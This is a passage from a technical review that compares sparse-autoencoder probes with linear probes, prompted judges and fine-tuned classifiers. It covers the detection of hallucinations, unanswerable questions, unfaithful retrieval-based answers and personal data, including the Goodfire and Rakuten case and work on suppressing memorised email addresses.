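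To choose the latents, they estimated how strongly each one pushes the model towards the wrong answer:

C(i) = z(i) × d(i)·(u_wrong − u_correct)

The vector d(i) is the latent's decoder direction, and u_wrong and u_correct are the columns of the model's last matrix that score the wrong and the correct token. If a latent has a value of 3, and each unit adds 0.5 to the wrong token's score and 0.1 to the correct token's score, then C(i) is 3 × (0.5 − 0.1) = 1.2. The researchers averaged the absolute value of C(i) over the training examples and kept the 100 latents with the highest averages. The formula covers only a latent's direct effect on the output, so it omits the effects that a latent in layer 23 has through the 18 layers after it.

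Finally, they trained a logistic regression with an L1 penalty on 1,260 examples from HaluEval, a hallucination benchmark. They used questions from another benchmark, TriviaQA, only to test transfer. The table compares the AUC of HalluSAE with those of its closest competitors and of semantic entropy, a method that samples several answers to the same question and measures how much their meanings vary:

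| Detector | Input | HaluEval | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalluSAE | 100 latents from layers 23–35 | 0.929 | 0.804 |
| HaloScope | raw activations from six layers between 30 and 40 | 0.844 | 0.789 |
| SAPLMA | raw activations from layer 35 | 0.791 | 0.643 |
| Semantic entropy | ten sampled answers | 0.628 | 0.719 |

On TriviaQA, HalluSAE beat HaloScope, the best detector on raw activations, by only 1.5 points. Neither HaloScope nor SAPLMA is the right control. SAPLMA was a linear probe trained on the same examples, but it used a single layer. HaloScope was a small neural network with 21,504 inputs, a lot for 1,260 examples. Chen and colleagues did not train a linear probe on layers 23–35, so their results don't separate the benefit of the SAE from the benefit of choosing better layers.

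Another of their experiments suggests that the choice of layers matters. When they took the 100 latents from layers 29–41 instead, a range that includes all of HaloScope's layers, the AUC fell to 0.88 on HaluEval and 0.78 on TriviaQA. On roughly the same layers as HaloScope, the SAE probe kept about half its lead over HaloScope on HaluEval and lost it on TriviaQA.

The exact figures are also uncertain, because the paper gives the size of the HaluEval test set as both 270 and 360, and the AUC on TriviaQA as both 0.804 and 0.840. The paper also seems to have used all 1,800 HaluEval examples, including the test examples, to choose the layers. This could slightly inflate the HaluEval score but not the TriviaQA one. Some latents may be too specific to transfer. For example, one was most active on answers that wrongly gave the year 1993.

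### Whether the question can be answered

A detector for the second check has to identify when a passage lacks the information that a question asks for. Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025) tested this on a Gemma 2 chat model in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*. They compared linear probes with probes that used a single latent, training both on 2,000 questions from SQuAD, a reading test in which some passages don't contain the answer. On new SQuAD questions, the best latents had an accuracy of about 0.8 at layer 31 and the linear probes about 0.9. The linear probe had an advantage because it fitted thousands of weights to SQuAD, while the single-latent probe fitted only a slope and a constant.

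Transfer was the more important test. The researchers tried both kinds of probe on four other datasets:

- **IDK** has short passages with simple questions. One passage reports the arrest of a suspect, and the question asks where it happened.
- **BoolQ** has yes-or-no questions, and its unanswerable examples pair a question with a passage from a similar example.
- **Equations** asks for results such as n × t, where the prompt may not give the value of t.
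- **Celebrities** mentions either a famous actor or an invented name and asks for the person's age.

Neither the sparse autoencoder latents nor the linear probe transferred reliably. A few of the top latents matched the linear probe on IDK, and both kinds of probe did well on equations. Some latents did fairly well on celebrities, where the linear probe did badly, but the latents did badly on BoolQ. The linear probe's results outside SQuAD also varied a lot with the training sample, even though it learned similar directions each time. Rewording the prompt template made little difference to either kind, so the probes were not just reacting to a particular phrasing.

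The transfer may be erratic partly because the datasets don't all test the same thing. The text about an actor never gives an age, so whether the model can answer depends on what it knows about the actor. This is the first of the three checks, and there is no reason to expect a probe trained to detect gaps in a passage to pass it. When Heindrich and colleagues searched each dataset separately, they found latents with an accuracy above 0.8 on every one, but these were not the latents they had selected on SQuAD, so a developer with only SQuAD labels would not have found them. Combining up to five latents improved the results on SQuAD but did not improve transfer.

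The main comparison used each latent's value before the function σ sets most values to zero. This value is a weighted sum of the activation's entries plus a constant, so a probe on one such value is a linear probe whose direction the SAE learned without labels. The experiment therefore mostly compared SAE directions with directions fitted to SQuAD. The SAE directions sometimes transferred better, which supports using SAEs as a source of directions, but sparsity played no part in this result. With values taken after σ, fewer latents were useful, but the overall pattern was the same.

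### Whether the answer follows its source

The third check matters most in retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), where a system retrieves documents and has the model answer from them. RAGLens, a detector by Xiong and colleagues, takes each latent's highest value across the answer, keeps 1,000 latents and combines their values using a generalised additive model.

The main test of RAGLens was RAGTruth, a human-labelled benchmark with three tasks: answering questions from passages, summarising news, and describing a business from structured data (data-to-text). RAGLens reached an AUC of 0.84 on responses from Llama-2-7B and 0.90 on responses from Llama-2-13B. The best earlier detectors in the comparison were ReDeEP, with 0.75 on the 7B model, and ITI, with 0.85 on the 13B model. Both also used the models' internal values.

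Transfer was uneven. The table shows AUCs for detectors that used Llama-2-7B activations. AggreFact consists of news summaries, and TofuEval consists of meeting summaries.

| Trained on | Tested on RAGTruth | Tested on AggreFact | Tested on TofuEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAGTruth | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.76 |
| AggreFact | 0.53 | 0.83 | 0.61 |
| TofuEval | 0.77 | 0.62 | 0.78 |

The detector trained on AggreFact was barely better than guessing on RAGTruth, and the version for Llama-2-13B scored 0.47. Xiong and colleagues attribute the difference to task variety, because RAGTruth covers three tasks and the other two datasets cover one each. But the detector trained on TofuEval, one of the single-task datasets, scored 0.77 on RAGTruth, so task variety can't be the whole explanation. AggreFact's summaries come from older models such as BART and T5, which may make different kinds of errors.

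A few hand-picked examples suggest that the latents compare an answer with its source. One latent in Llama-3.1-8B is active on precise numbers that the source doesn't support. In one example, an article gave January 1 as the start of eligibility for a medal, and the model's summary added the year 2021. When the researchers inserted 2021 into the article, the latent became much less active on the date. When they inserted 2023 instead, it stayed highly active. In a question-answering example, it also became less active when they removed the source passages. This latent apparently responds to a mismatch with a source, so it would be of little use for catching false statements that a model makes from memory.

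It is less clear how much the sparsity of the latents contributes. In tests with a small Llama model, the values before σ gave better detectors than the latents. Like the values in the answerability test, these are a linear map of the raw activation, so each input to the detector is the highest output of a fixed linear probe on any token. RAGLens is still more than a linear probe, because taking the maximum and applying curves are both non-linear steps. But in this setting, its success can't be due to setting most values to zero.

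The directions still come from the SAE, but the earlier comparison with raw activations showed that they help mainly when the detector has only a few inputs. Pooling also improved detection on summaries, where the AUC was 0.82 with max pooling and 0.75 with only the last token.

### A spurious correlation in RAGTruth

A detector that scores well on RAGTruth may not be good at detecting hallucinations. In *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*, Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025) traced the leading scores largely to a correlation between the type of task and whether an answer was labelled as hallucinated. Llama-2-7B hallucinated in 86% of its data-to-text answers, compared with 52% of its answers to questions and 46% of its summaries.

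The researchers therefore tried a rule that flags every answer from the data-to-text task, regardless of content. The table compares its AUC with those of three published methods. SAPLMA trains a classifier on activations. SEP is a linear probe that estimates semantic entropy. ReDeEP measures how much the model draws on the source through attention and how much its feed-forward blocks add from memory.

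| Detector | Llama-2-7B | Llama-2-13B |
|---|---|---|
| Flag every data-to-text answer | 0.71 | 0.81 |
| SAPLMA | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| SEP | 0.71 | 0.81 |
| ReDeEP, better version | 0.75 | 0.82 |

Data-to-text prompts contain JSON, and a linear probe on Llama-2-7B's activations could identify these prompts perfectly. A detector could easily learn to recognise the format instead of the hallucinations, and the scores on separate tasks suggest that this happened to a large extent. With Llama-2-7B, the token-level version of ReDeEP had an AUC of 0.73 overall, but only 0.64 on question answering, 0.58 on summaries and 0.40 on data-to-text.

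Dubanowska and colleagues also trained three classifiers of their own on Llama-2-7B: a logistic regression and a random forest on raw activations, and a classifier on SAE latents. Neither the SAE classifier nor the logistic regression had a clear advantage. The SAE classifier scored 0.71 on question answering, 0.64 on data-to-text and 0.62 on summaries, while the logistic regression scored 0.69, 0.66 and 0.64. When the researchers trained on RAGTruth and tested on SQuAD, all the methods scored between 0.48 and 0.55 overall.

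That transfer result may look somewhat worse than it is. The SAE classifier's reported AUCs match the average of its accuracies on the two classes, so they seem to have been calculated from its yes-or-no decisions instead of its scores. The same appears to be true of the logistic regression and the random forest. In the opposite test, from SQuAD to RAGTruth, the SAE classifier flagged every answer, so an AUC calculated this way is 0.50 however well its scores ranked the answers. A better threshold might have helped. But SAPLMA's AUCs seem to have been calculated from its scores, and they also fell to between 0.44 and 0.56 on SQuAD, so a bad threshold isn't the only problem.

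RAGLens's main results combine the three tasks without controlling for the correlation. Its AUCs of 0.84 and 0.90 are well above the simple rule's 0.71 and 0.81, so it must have learned something else as well. But a rough calculation from the hallucination rates in the Llama-2-7B test set shows that a detector that ranked every data-to-text answer above all the others could score 0.84 overall with an AUC of only about 0.78 within each of the two groups.

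Xiong and colleagues do provide a partial control, because they also trained and tested RAGLens on one task at a time. The type of task can't help a detector there. However, these scores seem to combine answers from all six models in RAGTruth, which creates another possible shortcut. GPT-4 hallucinated in 4% of its question-answering responses and Llama-2-7B in 52%, so a detector could do well by recognising which model wrote the text. Each model contributed the same number of answers, so the hallucination rates listed by Dubanowska and colleagues are enough to estimate the AUC of a rule that knows only the writer:

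| Task | RAGLens with Llama-2-7B | Rule that knows only the writer |
|---|---|---|
| Question answering | 0.88 | about 0.73 |
| Summaries | 0.82 | about 0.78 |
| Data-to-text | 0.85 | about 0.85 |

This doesn't prove that RAGLens recognises the writer. After training on RAGTruth, it reached an AUC of 0.80 on AggreFact, which has a single task and different models. That is good evidence that it learned more than either shortcut, but only the question-answering score is far above what the writer's identity could explain. A cleaner test would use one task and one model at a time and include a linear probe with the same pooling.

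In the closest available comparison, the SAE method scored slightly lower than a linear probe. On Llama-2-7B's answers to all three tasks, RAGLens, which uses the SAE, had a balanced accuracy of 0.76. The linear probe, a logistic regression, had a reported AUC of 0.80, which is probably also a balanced accuracy. The difference of 0.04 is weak evidence that the linear probe is better, because the two studies may have divided the data differently and the probe's figure comes from its best layer.

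### Linear probes on long answers

Dubanowska and colleagues recommend defining a narrower target and marking the part of the answer that is wrong, rather than building a single detector for every kind of hallucination. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) do both in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*. Their detectors target invented names, dates, citations and similar details in long answers, and score each token as the model generates it.

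Labeling was the main difficulty. The researchers had Claude 4 Sonnet search the web for each detail and label it as supported or not. A human checker agreed with 84% of 50 sampled labels. In a test with deliberately inserted errors, the system found 81% of the errors and wrongly flagged 16% of the unchanged details. Some of these mistakes carry over to the detectors and their scores, because the same system labeled both the training and test data.

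The linear probe uses the activation at one layer close to the end of the model. Its training loss has two parts:

loss = (1 − ω) × Σ_i w(i) × L(y(i), p(i)) + ω × Σ_s L(y(s), highest p(i) in s)

Here L is the usual logistic regression loss, p(i) is the probe's output for token i, and s is a labelled stretch of text such as a date. The weight w(i) is 10 for tokens inside such stretches and 1 elsewhere. The first part trains the probe on every token. The second requires only one high score in each invented detail, because in "born in 2002" only the last digits may be wrong. During training, ω rises from 0 to 1, so the probe first learns from all tokens and then concentrates on the most informative ones.

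Obeso and colleagues compared the linear probe with three measures of the model's uncertainty, including semantic entropy, and with a LoRA probe. A LoRA probe also trains small extra matrices inside the model, so it can change the activations to make hallucinations easier to detect. The table gives AUCs for Llama-3.1-8B. The probes were not trained on HealthBench (medical questions) or MATH.

| Test set | Best uncertainty measure | Linear probe | LoRA probe |
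|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact, long answers | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.89 |
| HealthBench, long answers | 0.67 | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| TriviaQA, short answers | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.97 |
| MATH, worked solutions | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.88 |

The linear probe was far better than the uncertainty measures on long answers, and its performance did not drop on the unfamiliar medical questions. Dubanowska and colleagues, by contrast, found near-random transfer. The narrower target, the labels on individual details and the much larger training set of about 25,000 answers may explain the difference. On short answers, a simple measure of uncertainty about the next token did slightly better than the linear probe.

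The length of the training answers also affects how well probes work. Probes trained only on short answers, however many, had AUCs about 0.10 lower on long answers than probes trained on long ones. Training on long answers lowered AUC on short ones by less than 0.05. HalluSAE's training answers averaged about five tokens, so its results don't reliably indicate how well it would work on a full page of text.

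The LoRA probes also worked on text generated by other models, usually with an AUC within 0.02 to 0.04 of the score on their own model's text. When a probe is used on another model's text, it can't be detecting the uncertainty of the model that generated it, because it has no access to that model's activations. It presumably detects that a statement conflicts with what the probe's own model has learned, or resembles the kind of detail that models tend to invent.

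This study didn't include an SAE probe, so it doesn't show which kind of probe detects hallucination better in long answers, but it does provide a baseline for an SAE probe to beat. Later work has mostly tried more complex probes. *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models* (2025) replaces the linear probe with a small neural network and reports better detection on individual tokens. *Features as Rewards* (2026) uses one probe to find where each name or other detail begins and ends, and a second to judge whether it is invented. Two more probes grade the model's corrections and retractions, and the grades serve as a reward for training the model.

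Even the better detectors are not yet reliable enough for most uses. At a false-positive rate of 10%, the linear probe for Llama-3.1-8B found 59% of the invented details in LongFact. In an answer with 40 true details and 10 invented ones, it would catch about six invented details and wrongly flag four true ones. In another test, Llama-3.3-70B stopped and declined to answer whenever a LoRA probe's score became too high. The remaining answers were more accurate, but reducing hallucinations meaningfully also eliminated about half of the correct answers.

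Detectors that focus on invented details can also miss the many false statements that connect real things in the wrong way. For example, "The capital of Australia is Sydney" contains no invented name, so a detector trained to find invented names has no obvious token to flag.

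## Detecting personal data

The best-known success of SAE probes is in detecting personal data. In 2025, Goodfire and the Japanese company Rakuten tested several detectors on real customer messages. SAE probes performed better than the other kinds of probe, and Rakuten began using them. Goodfire describes this as the first known case of a business using SAEs to guard a language model.

### Labelling tokens and counting items

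The Rakuten detector labels each token as a name, address, phone number, email or none. But an address usually covers several tokens, and a filter that catches only some of them can still give a person away. Goodfire therefore scored whole items, using two rules:

- An exact match means that the detector marked all of the item's tokens and no others.
- A partial match means that it marked at least half of the item's tokens as personal data of any type.

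Suppose an address has six tokens. A detector that marks only the first four gets a partial match but leaves the end of the address visible. A detector that marks all six and the word before them fails the exact-match rule, although it covers the whole address. A privacy filter needs to cover items completely, and neither rule measures exactly that.

Because misses were the costlier error, recall was the main measure.

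Marking whole items of personal data correctly is harder than labelling individual tokens. In its model card for Privacy Filter, a small model fine-tuned to mark personal data, OpenAI (2026) reports both scores. On a multilingual synthetic benchmark, the model's F1 was 0.96 for tokens and 0.93 for items. On passwords and other secrets in computer code, the scores were 0.84 and 0.62, partly because the model often got the boundaries slightly wrong. To keep boundaries consistent, the model also labels whether each token begins, continues or ends an item, and the software picks the best valid sequence of labels for the whole text.

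Detectors also rely heavily on nearby clues. OpenAI tested its Privacy Filter on phone numbers in short sentences such as "442 222 47571 is my home landline number". It found 92% of the numbers when the clue came first, 57% when the clue came afterwards and 32% when there was no clue. Privacy Filter can attend to later words, but an ordinary language model cannot, so a probe on its activations has less context for each word.

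### The Rakuten detector step by step

*How Rakuten secures reliable AI experiences for 44M+ monthly users*, a customer story on Goodfire's website, describes a detector meant to stop customers' details from reaching the companies that supply the language models. The detector had to run cheaply on every message and handle both English and Japanese, with only synthetic data for training.

The team built and used the detector as follows:

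1. They trained an SAE with 32,768 latents on activations from the end of layer 12 of Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers. The training text came from English and Japanese web pages.
2. They had a language model write synthetic messages containing personal data, with a label for each token.
3. They cut the messages into chunks of at most 128 tokens and ran Llama on each chunk.
4. They passed each token's activation through the SAE, whose weights no longer changed, to get its latents.
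5. They trained a random forest to predict each token's label from these latents.
6. In use, Llama runs beside the main model, and Rakuten filters out the items that the probe finds.

At test time, consecutive chunks overlapped by 32 tokens, so an address cut off in one chunk might appear whole in a neighbouring one.

The SAE used a variant of TopK that keeps the strongest latents across a whole sequence instead of a fixed number on each token. A token with a lot to represent can therefore have more active latents than a comma. Whether a weak latent stays active on one token also depends partly on the other tokens in the sequence, including later ones.

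Goodfire compared this detector with XGBoost and a random forest on raw activations, and with two attention probes, one on raw activations and one on latents. For comparison, the team also fine-tuned DeBERTa, a language model designed for analysing text rather than generating it, on the same task.

There were three test sets. The first contained synthetic messages from the same source as the training data. The second mixed these with synthetic messages whose format and class balance were closer to real traffic. The third contained real messages to Rakuten's AI agent, which varied more in format and length and had a different mix of personal data. The team had no access to these real messages, so it could not tailor the training data to them.

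### What happened on real messages

The SAE probes had the highest recall, and their performance dropped the least when the test moved from synthetic to real messages. The drop was far larger for probes on raw activations. Attention probes came closer to the SAE probes but still transferred less well, even after Goodfire tried many settings and several designs.

The SAE probe was the best probe in the comparison, but a fine-tuned DeBERTa, which is considerably smaller than Llama, did as well on exact matches and better on partial ones. The customer story's claim of "best-in-class recall" therefore fits these results only if the class excludes fine-tuned models. Rakuten could still have good reasons to prefer a probe, such as the low cost of adding more probes to a model that is already running. Goodfire also found the probe at least ten times cheaper than prompting a large model of similar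 accuracy.

On synthetic messages like those in training, SAE probes did better than probes on raw activations in Japanese and in the two languages combined, but not in English alone. The Japanese figures come from a different set-up, with the chat version of Llama, a slightly different SAE and four times as many latents per dimension, so it is hard to tell how much of the difference was due to the language.

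Goodfire also introduced label errors into between 1% and 50% of the training data. SAE probes generally did better than raw probes with these errors, even in English. Kantamneni and colleagues had found no average advantage for SAE probes when they flipped labels in their general benchmark. The errors in the Rakuten test were milder, though, because they only changed one type of personal data into another, so a detector trained on a name labelled as an address still learns that the name is personal.

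Annotators of real data make a worse error: they miss some items entirely. When OpenAI checked the multilingual benchmark, it found about 10,000 unlabelled items in roughly 8,000 examples. A test that relabelled names as "none" would better reflect these omissions and show whether SAE probes also cope with errors that teach them to miss personal data.

### How far to trust the comparison

The main SAE probe used a random forest, and the main raw probe used XGBoost. Goodfire also tested a random forest on raw activations, so the difference in classifiers can't be the whole explanation. But random forests and XGBoost both use decision trees, which may suit SAE latents better than raw activations.

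The natural comparison is therefore with logistic regression on raw activations. Goodfire found XGBoost better, but doesn't say which data it compared them on. If it used synthetic data, XGBoost may have scored higher by fitting the style of the synthetic messages, and the simpler probe might have transferred better to real ones. Goodfire doesn't report the linear probe's recall on the real messages, which would settle this.

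The choice of classifier must also have mattered, because an attention probe on SAE latents did worse than the random forest. However, only the attention probes were trained with class weights, which complicates the comparison. Class weights usually make a classifier flag more tokens, which tends to raise recall. F1, which Goodfire also reports, is less sensitive to this because it also depends on false alarms.

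The post calls the probe's latents very interpretable, but it doesn't list them or show what they respond to. Readers therefore can't check whether the probe relies on latents for street names and phone numbers or on quirks of the synthetic messages.

Goodfire has an interest in the outcome because it sells interpretability tools and used this project to advertise them. Several Rakuten employees co-wrote the post. The post does include unflattering results, such as DeBERTa's lead on partial matches and the lack of an advantage in English. But outsiders can't repeat the most important test because the messages are private, so for now the result is a promising case study.

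### Why the result might differ from earlier ones

The team was surprised that SAE probes performed best, and suggested four reasons: a larger shift between training and test data, an SAE with fewer latents, labels for individual tokens, and Japanese text. Other studies provide some evidence on each.

SAE probes can do worse than raw-activation probes even when the test data is very unfamiliar. *When Benchmarks Lie* collected 18 datasets of malicious and harmless prompts, then repeatedly trained a probe on all but one and tested it on the one left out. For Llama-3.1-8B, the raw probe's AUC fell from 0.996 in ordinary tests to 0.912, but the SAE probe reached only 0.838. The two probes used different layers, although this probably matters little because raw activations from both layers gave almost the same accuracy. The Rakuten probes had an advantage even on familiar Japanese messages, so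 unfamiliar test data is neither sufficient nor necessary for SAE probes to do better.

The main Rakuten SAE had 8 latents per activation dimension, and Goodfire suspects that wider SAEs split concepts into pieces that transfer badly. However, Kantamneni and colleagues found no average advantage in their label-noise test, which used one of their narrowest SAEs, with 16,384 latents for 3,584 dimensions, or fewer than 5 per dimension. Their test on shifted data used an SAE with about 37 per dimension, so a narrower one might have transferred better. Rakuten's Japanese SAE had 32 per dimension and its probe still had an advantage, but only on familiar data. Width might explain some of the robustness on real messages, but it can't explain every advantage the team found.

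**Token-level labels.** Most earlier studies gave each text a single label. A latent that is active on parts of an address matches a token label directly, whereas "harmful" may depend on a whole request. This explanation is plausible, but a detector can use token positions without an SAE. *Speculative Probing* (2026) describes a test in which researchers inserted personal data into half of a set of long documents. A small neural network on one pooled activation classified 72% of 100 test documents correctly, while two detectors that used token positions classified all of them correctly. None of the three used an SAE. Rakuten's probes on raw activations also labelled every token, so the explanation holds only if latents suit such labels better than raw activations do.

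Llama 3.1 does not officially support Japanese, so it may represent Japanese names and addresses less clearly. Specialised detectors also struggle with Japanese. In one set of synthetic sentences with a clue before each item of personal data, OpenAI's Privacy Filter found 96% of the items in English and 76% in Japanese. An SAE may help because it can learn from unlabelled text. The Rakuten SAE had processed many Japanese web pages, while the raw probe learned only from the labelled messages. Anthropic's bioweapons SAE had a similar advantage from its extra biology text.

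SAEs learn latents for particular languages. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) found some that respond to Japanese grammatical particles, and others in deeper layers that respond to politeness markers and technical terms. But latents that work in one language don't necessarily work as well in another. Gallifant and colleagues detected toxic text best when they trained and tested probes in the same language, and saw moderate declines when they trained in English or translated the inputs. This supports Rakuten's approach of including Japanese when training both the SAE and the probe.

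Japanese text is the explanation that best fits the language results, since SAE probes had no advantage on clean English messages. But it doesn't explain why they also did better in English when the labels contained errors. There may be more than one cause, and the published comparisons change too many things at once to tell the causes apart.

A better experiment would vary the four conditions independently:

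| Condition | Options |
|---|---|
| Test data | synthetic or real messages |
| SAE width | 8 or 32 latents per dimension |
| Labels | one per token or one per message |
| Language | English or Japanese |

This gives 16 combinations. In each, researchers would train logistic regression and a random forest on both latents and raw activations, then compare recall at the same false-positive rate. The two SAEs should have the same training text and L0. Otherwise the result would be as ambiguous as Tyagi and Heimersheim's, whose narrower SAE did better but also had more active latents. If the advantage of SAE probes disappeared whenever the text was English, language would be the main cause. If it appeared only with the narrow SAE on real messages, concept splitting would look like the right explanation.

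Goodfire and Rakuten could answer part of the question without new training by reporting the results on real messages separately for English and Japanese. If SAE probes had a clear advantage on real English messages, that would show they can transfer better without any help from Japanese. Researchers could also ask people to write realistic messages with invented details, then publish the messages so that other teams can check the findings.

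### Personal data that a model has memorised

The Rakuten detector finds details that a user has typed. A model can also reveal details that it memorised in training, such as a person's email address. To prevent this, researchers use latents to change what the model writes rather than to flag text. Success at one task doesn't imply success at the other, because an email address could be easy to detect in a model's representations even if there is no simple way to stop the model from recalling one.

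Frikha, Ar Razi and colleagues (2025) made the best-known attempt in *PrivacyScalpel*. They fine-tuned two models on Enron emails, which contain real email addresses, and then tried to extract the addresses with 13,200 prompts. Some prompts, for example, gave the model a person's name and the words "The email address of". Gemma2-2B gave the correct address in 5.15% of cases.

To choose a layer, the researchers trained linear probes to recognise texts that contain an email address. The probe on layer 9 of Gemma was the most accurate at 94.7%, although the probe on the worst layer still reached 91.5%. They trained an SAE on layer 9 with 65,536 latents, up to 512 of them active per token. As the model generated each token, they changed the latents and used the SAE's decoder to convert them back into an activation.

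They tried two kinds of change. Ablation sets to zero the latents with the highest values on email addresses. Steering instead moves the active latents along a chosen direction:

z′ = z + α × v

Here v points from texts without email addresses towards texts with them, so a negative α moves the model away from writing one. The researchers took v either from the weights of a probe or from the difference between the two groups' average latents. They also applied the same changes directly to the raw activation. The table shows the results for Gemma2-2B, with accuracy averaged over three question-answering benchmarks:

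| Change | Leaks, with SAE | Accuracy, with SAE | Leaks, without SAE | Accuracy, without SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.15% | 58.52% | 5.15% | 58.77% |
| Ablate 1,000 units | 0.03% | 58.25% | 2.83% | 58.07% |
| Ablate 2,000 units | 0.01% | 58.05% | 0.01% | 55.40% |
| Steer with a probe on selected units, α = −300 | 0.00% | 58.19% | 0.03% | 58.07% |
| Steer with the difference in means, α = −200 | 0.00% | 56.60% | 0.00% | 57.25% |

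The SAE seems to help most with ablation, but that comparison is uneven. Ablating 2,000 of the 2,304 numbers in a Gemma2-2B activation erases most of it, while 2,000 latents are only about 3% of the SAE. Steering is a fairer comparison. The SAE made little difference when steering used the probe's direction, and it lowered accuracy somewhat when steering used the difference in means. On Llama2-7B, steering with a probe on all the latents had a clearer advantage. At α = −20, it stopped every leak and kept accuracy at 65.3%, compared with 63.9% without the SAE.

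The experiments cover only email addresses and a single fine-tuning dataset. The accuracy tests cover science and everyday knowledge, so they would not show whether the model had lost the ability to write email addresses in general. If it had, it might give a wrong address when a user asked it to copy one from a message.

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Logprob Without Causal Verification*, tested for this kind of general damage. They changed activations along the direction of one selected latent, then made a change of the same size in a random direction. If both changes lower the probability the model assigns to personal data, the effect may come from disturbing the model rather than from removing anything specific to that data. They tested 36 combinations of three models, three layers and four types of data: names, patient numbers, phone numbers and emails.

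In 17 of the 36 combinations, changing the latent lowered the probability of the personal data enough to look like a success. Only one combination also passed the stricter test, which required an effect at least five times that of a random direction on two measures. In layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B, random directions had a larger effect than the selected latent for all four types of data. Accuracy on medical and general-knowledge benchmarks changed by at most one percentage point in the combination that passed both tests, but fell by 12 to 34 points in two of the others.

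These results don't refute the findings of Frikha and colleagues, who changed many latents at once and used different models. The study by Lee and colleagues is also limited in an important way, because its test names, numbers and addresses did not appear in the fine-tuning data, so the models could not have memorised them there. It therefore tests whether a change is specific to personal data, not whether it prevents real leaks. A convincing test would combine the two approaches by using data that the model has memorised, with random changes of the same size as a control.

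*Neuralyzing the Trace* (2026) tries to make latents more specific by training an SAE to separate the information to be removed from the information to be kept, rather than searching an ordinary SAE for suitable latents. The training contrasts several versions of the same target with other text. On TOFU, a benchmark about invented authors, the resulting latents removed information about chosen authors roughly as well as competing methods did. This approach requires knowing in advance whose information to remove, whereas a filter like Rakuten's has to recognise names and addresses it has never processed before.

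## Comparing probes with prompted models and fine-tuned classifiers

Developers can also detect harmful requests, invented facts and personal data without a probe. They can prompt a language model to classify each text (an LLM judge) or fine-tune a model by training its own weights on labelled examples. Both methods are common in industry, so an SAE probe has to compete with them as well as with linear probes.

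### What each method requires

| Method | Labels | Computation | Access | When the rules change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLM judge | a few, to check it | a full pass over the text and instructions, plus a written answer | text only | edit the instructions |
| Fine-tuned classifier | usually thousands | a full pass, often through a small model | text only | relabel, retrain and retest |
| Linear probe | tens to thousands | almost none if the model is already running | activations | relabel and retrain |
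| SAE probe | tens to thousands, plus unlabelled text for the SAE | slightly more than a linear probe | activations and a matching SAE | relabel and retrain, but keep the SAE |

Suppose a company wants its privacy filter to cover passport numbers too. It can add a line to a prompted model's instructions, or label some examples and train another small probe, which leaves the existing probes unchanged. Goodfire points out that a fine-tuned model is harder to extend. The company must either train it further and check that it still finds names and addresses, or run a second model.

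Upgrading the chatbot, by contrast, doesn't require changing a judge or a fine-tuned classifier, because both work from text. A probe on the chatbot's activations needs retraining, and an SAE probe also needs a new SAE. Running the probe on a separate sidecar model, as Rakuten does, avoids this problem but adds the cost of a second model.

Outside developers who use a model through a paid interface usually can't get its activations, and even the company that runs the model needs special software to collect them. *Undercurrent* (2026), which presents such software, explains that serving systems process many users' requests in a single pass, mixing pieces of prompts with newly generated tokens. The software must therefore match each activation to its request before a probe can score it.

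### Asking a model, probing it, and doing both

Tillman and Mossing, of OpenAI, compared asking with probing in *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring*. They used a snapshot of ChatGPT-4o and four tasks:

- **Harassment** and **violence** used the same 2,610 passages, which experts had labelled by hand. The test set had 522 of them.
- **Hallucination** used GPT-4o's own answers to SimpleQA, a set of factual questions chosen because GPT-4o finds them hard. The test set had 2,030 answers.
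- **Sentiment** used film reviews, with 1,706 in the test set.

In the simplest method, the researchers showed the model a passage and asked, for example, whether it contained violence. The score was the difference between the model's scores for "Yes" and "No" as the next token. In a second method, which they call prompted probing, they asked the same question but trained a linear probe on the activation at the last token, just before the answer. They compared both methods with an ordinary last-token probe, which involved no question, and an SAE probe.

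The SAE had about 512,000 latents, with 64 active per token on average. Tillman and Mossing trained it on general text and then on chat data, none of it chosen for the four tasks. The SAE probe max-pooled the latents and kept the 1,000 with the largest difference in class means. The exact number kept made little difference, and with plenty of labels, ten latents were enough for competitive results on harassment.

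Prompted probing needed the fewest labels. Asking the model directly was a strong baseline, but every kind of probe could beat it with enough training data, and by a wide margin on hallucination. Tillman and Mossing conclude that combining asking and probing works better than either alone, though asking the question takes extra computation.

The SAE probe beat the ordinary last-token probe on three of the four tasks: harassment, violence and hallucination. With plenty of labels, it was about as good as prompted probing, without the extra pass. On sentiment, it did worse than the last-token probes when labels were scarce. An SAE probe on the last token alone did better there, so max pooling was probably the problem. The model may summarise a review's sentiment at its end, in which case the other tokens mostly add noise.

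The researchers also tested transfer on harassment and violence, from English to other languages and between single messages and longer conversations. In two of these four cases, the SAE probe transferred worse than an ordinary probe with the same score on familiar data. Prompted probing matched or beat the ordinary probe in all four. The SAE probe was weak mainly in transfer to other languages, where Bricken and colleagues had found their clearest advantage for latents. They had trained their SAE largely on text about the topic, which may explain the difference.

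These results have the same weakness as those of Gallifant and colleagues, because the SAE probe used every token and the ordinary probe used only one. Max pooling the raw activations made the ordinary probe worse, and Tillman and Mossing didn't try an attention-pooled probe. Pooled values from before the SAE's activation function worked as well as the latents, so the improvement didn't come from setting most values to zero.

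Adding the model's yes-or-no score to the prompted probe's score did no better than using the stronger score alone, and asking the question before running the SAE probe didn't help much either. Including up to 32 labelled examples in the question didn't improve the model's answers and tended to make them worse on harassment and violence.

The amount of computation needed to prompt a model about a passage depends on whether the question comes before or after the passage. Suppose a developer checks a 500-token passage for ten categories, with a 30-token question for each. If each question comes first, the model processes the passage ten times, for a total of about 5,300 tokens. If the questions come after the passage, the model can process the passage once and reuse the result, for a total of 800 tokens. Tillman and Mossing found that putting the question after the passage was almost as accurate,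 and they used that order for their main results.

The comparison probably underestimates what a prompted judge can do, because little effort went into wording the questions and the model had no chance to reason before answering. It also didn't include a classifier fine-tuned for the purpose, although the paper mentions that a much smaller fine-tuned moderation model, trained on more data, matched or slightly beat its best methods on harassment and violence.

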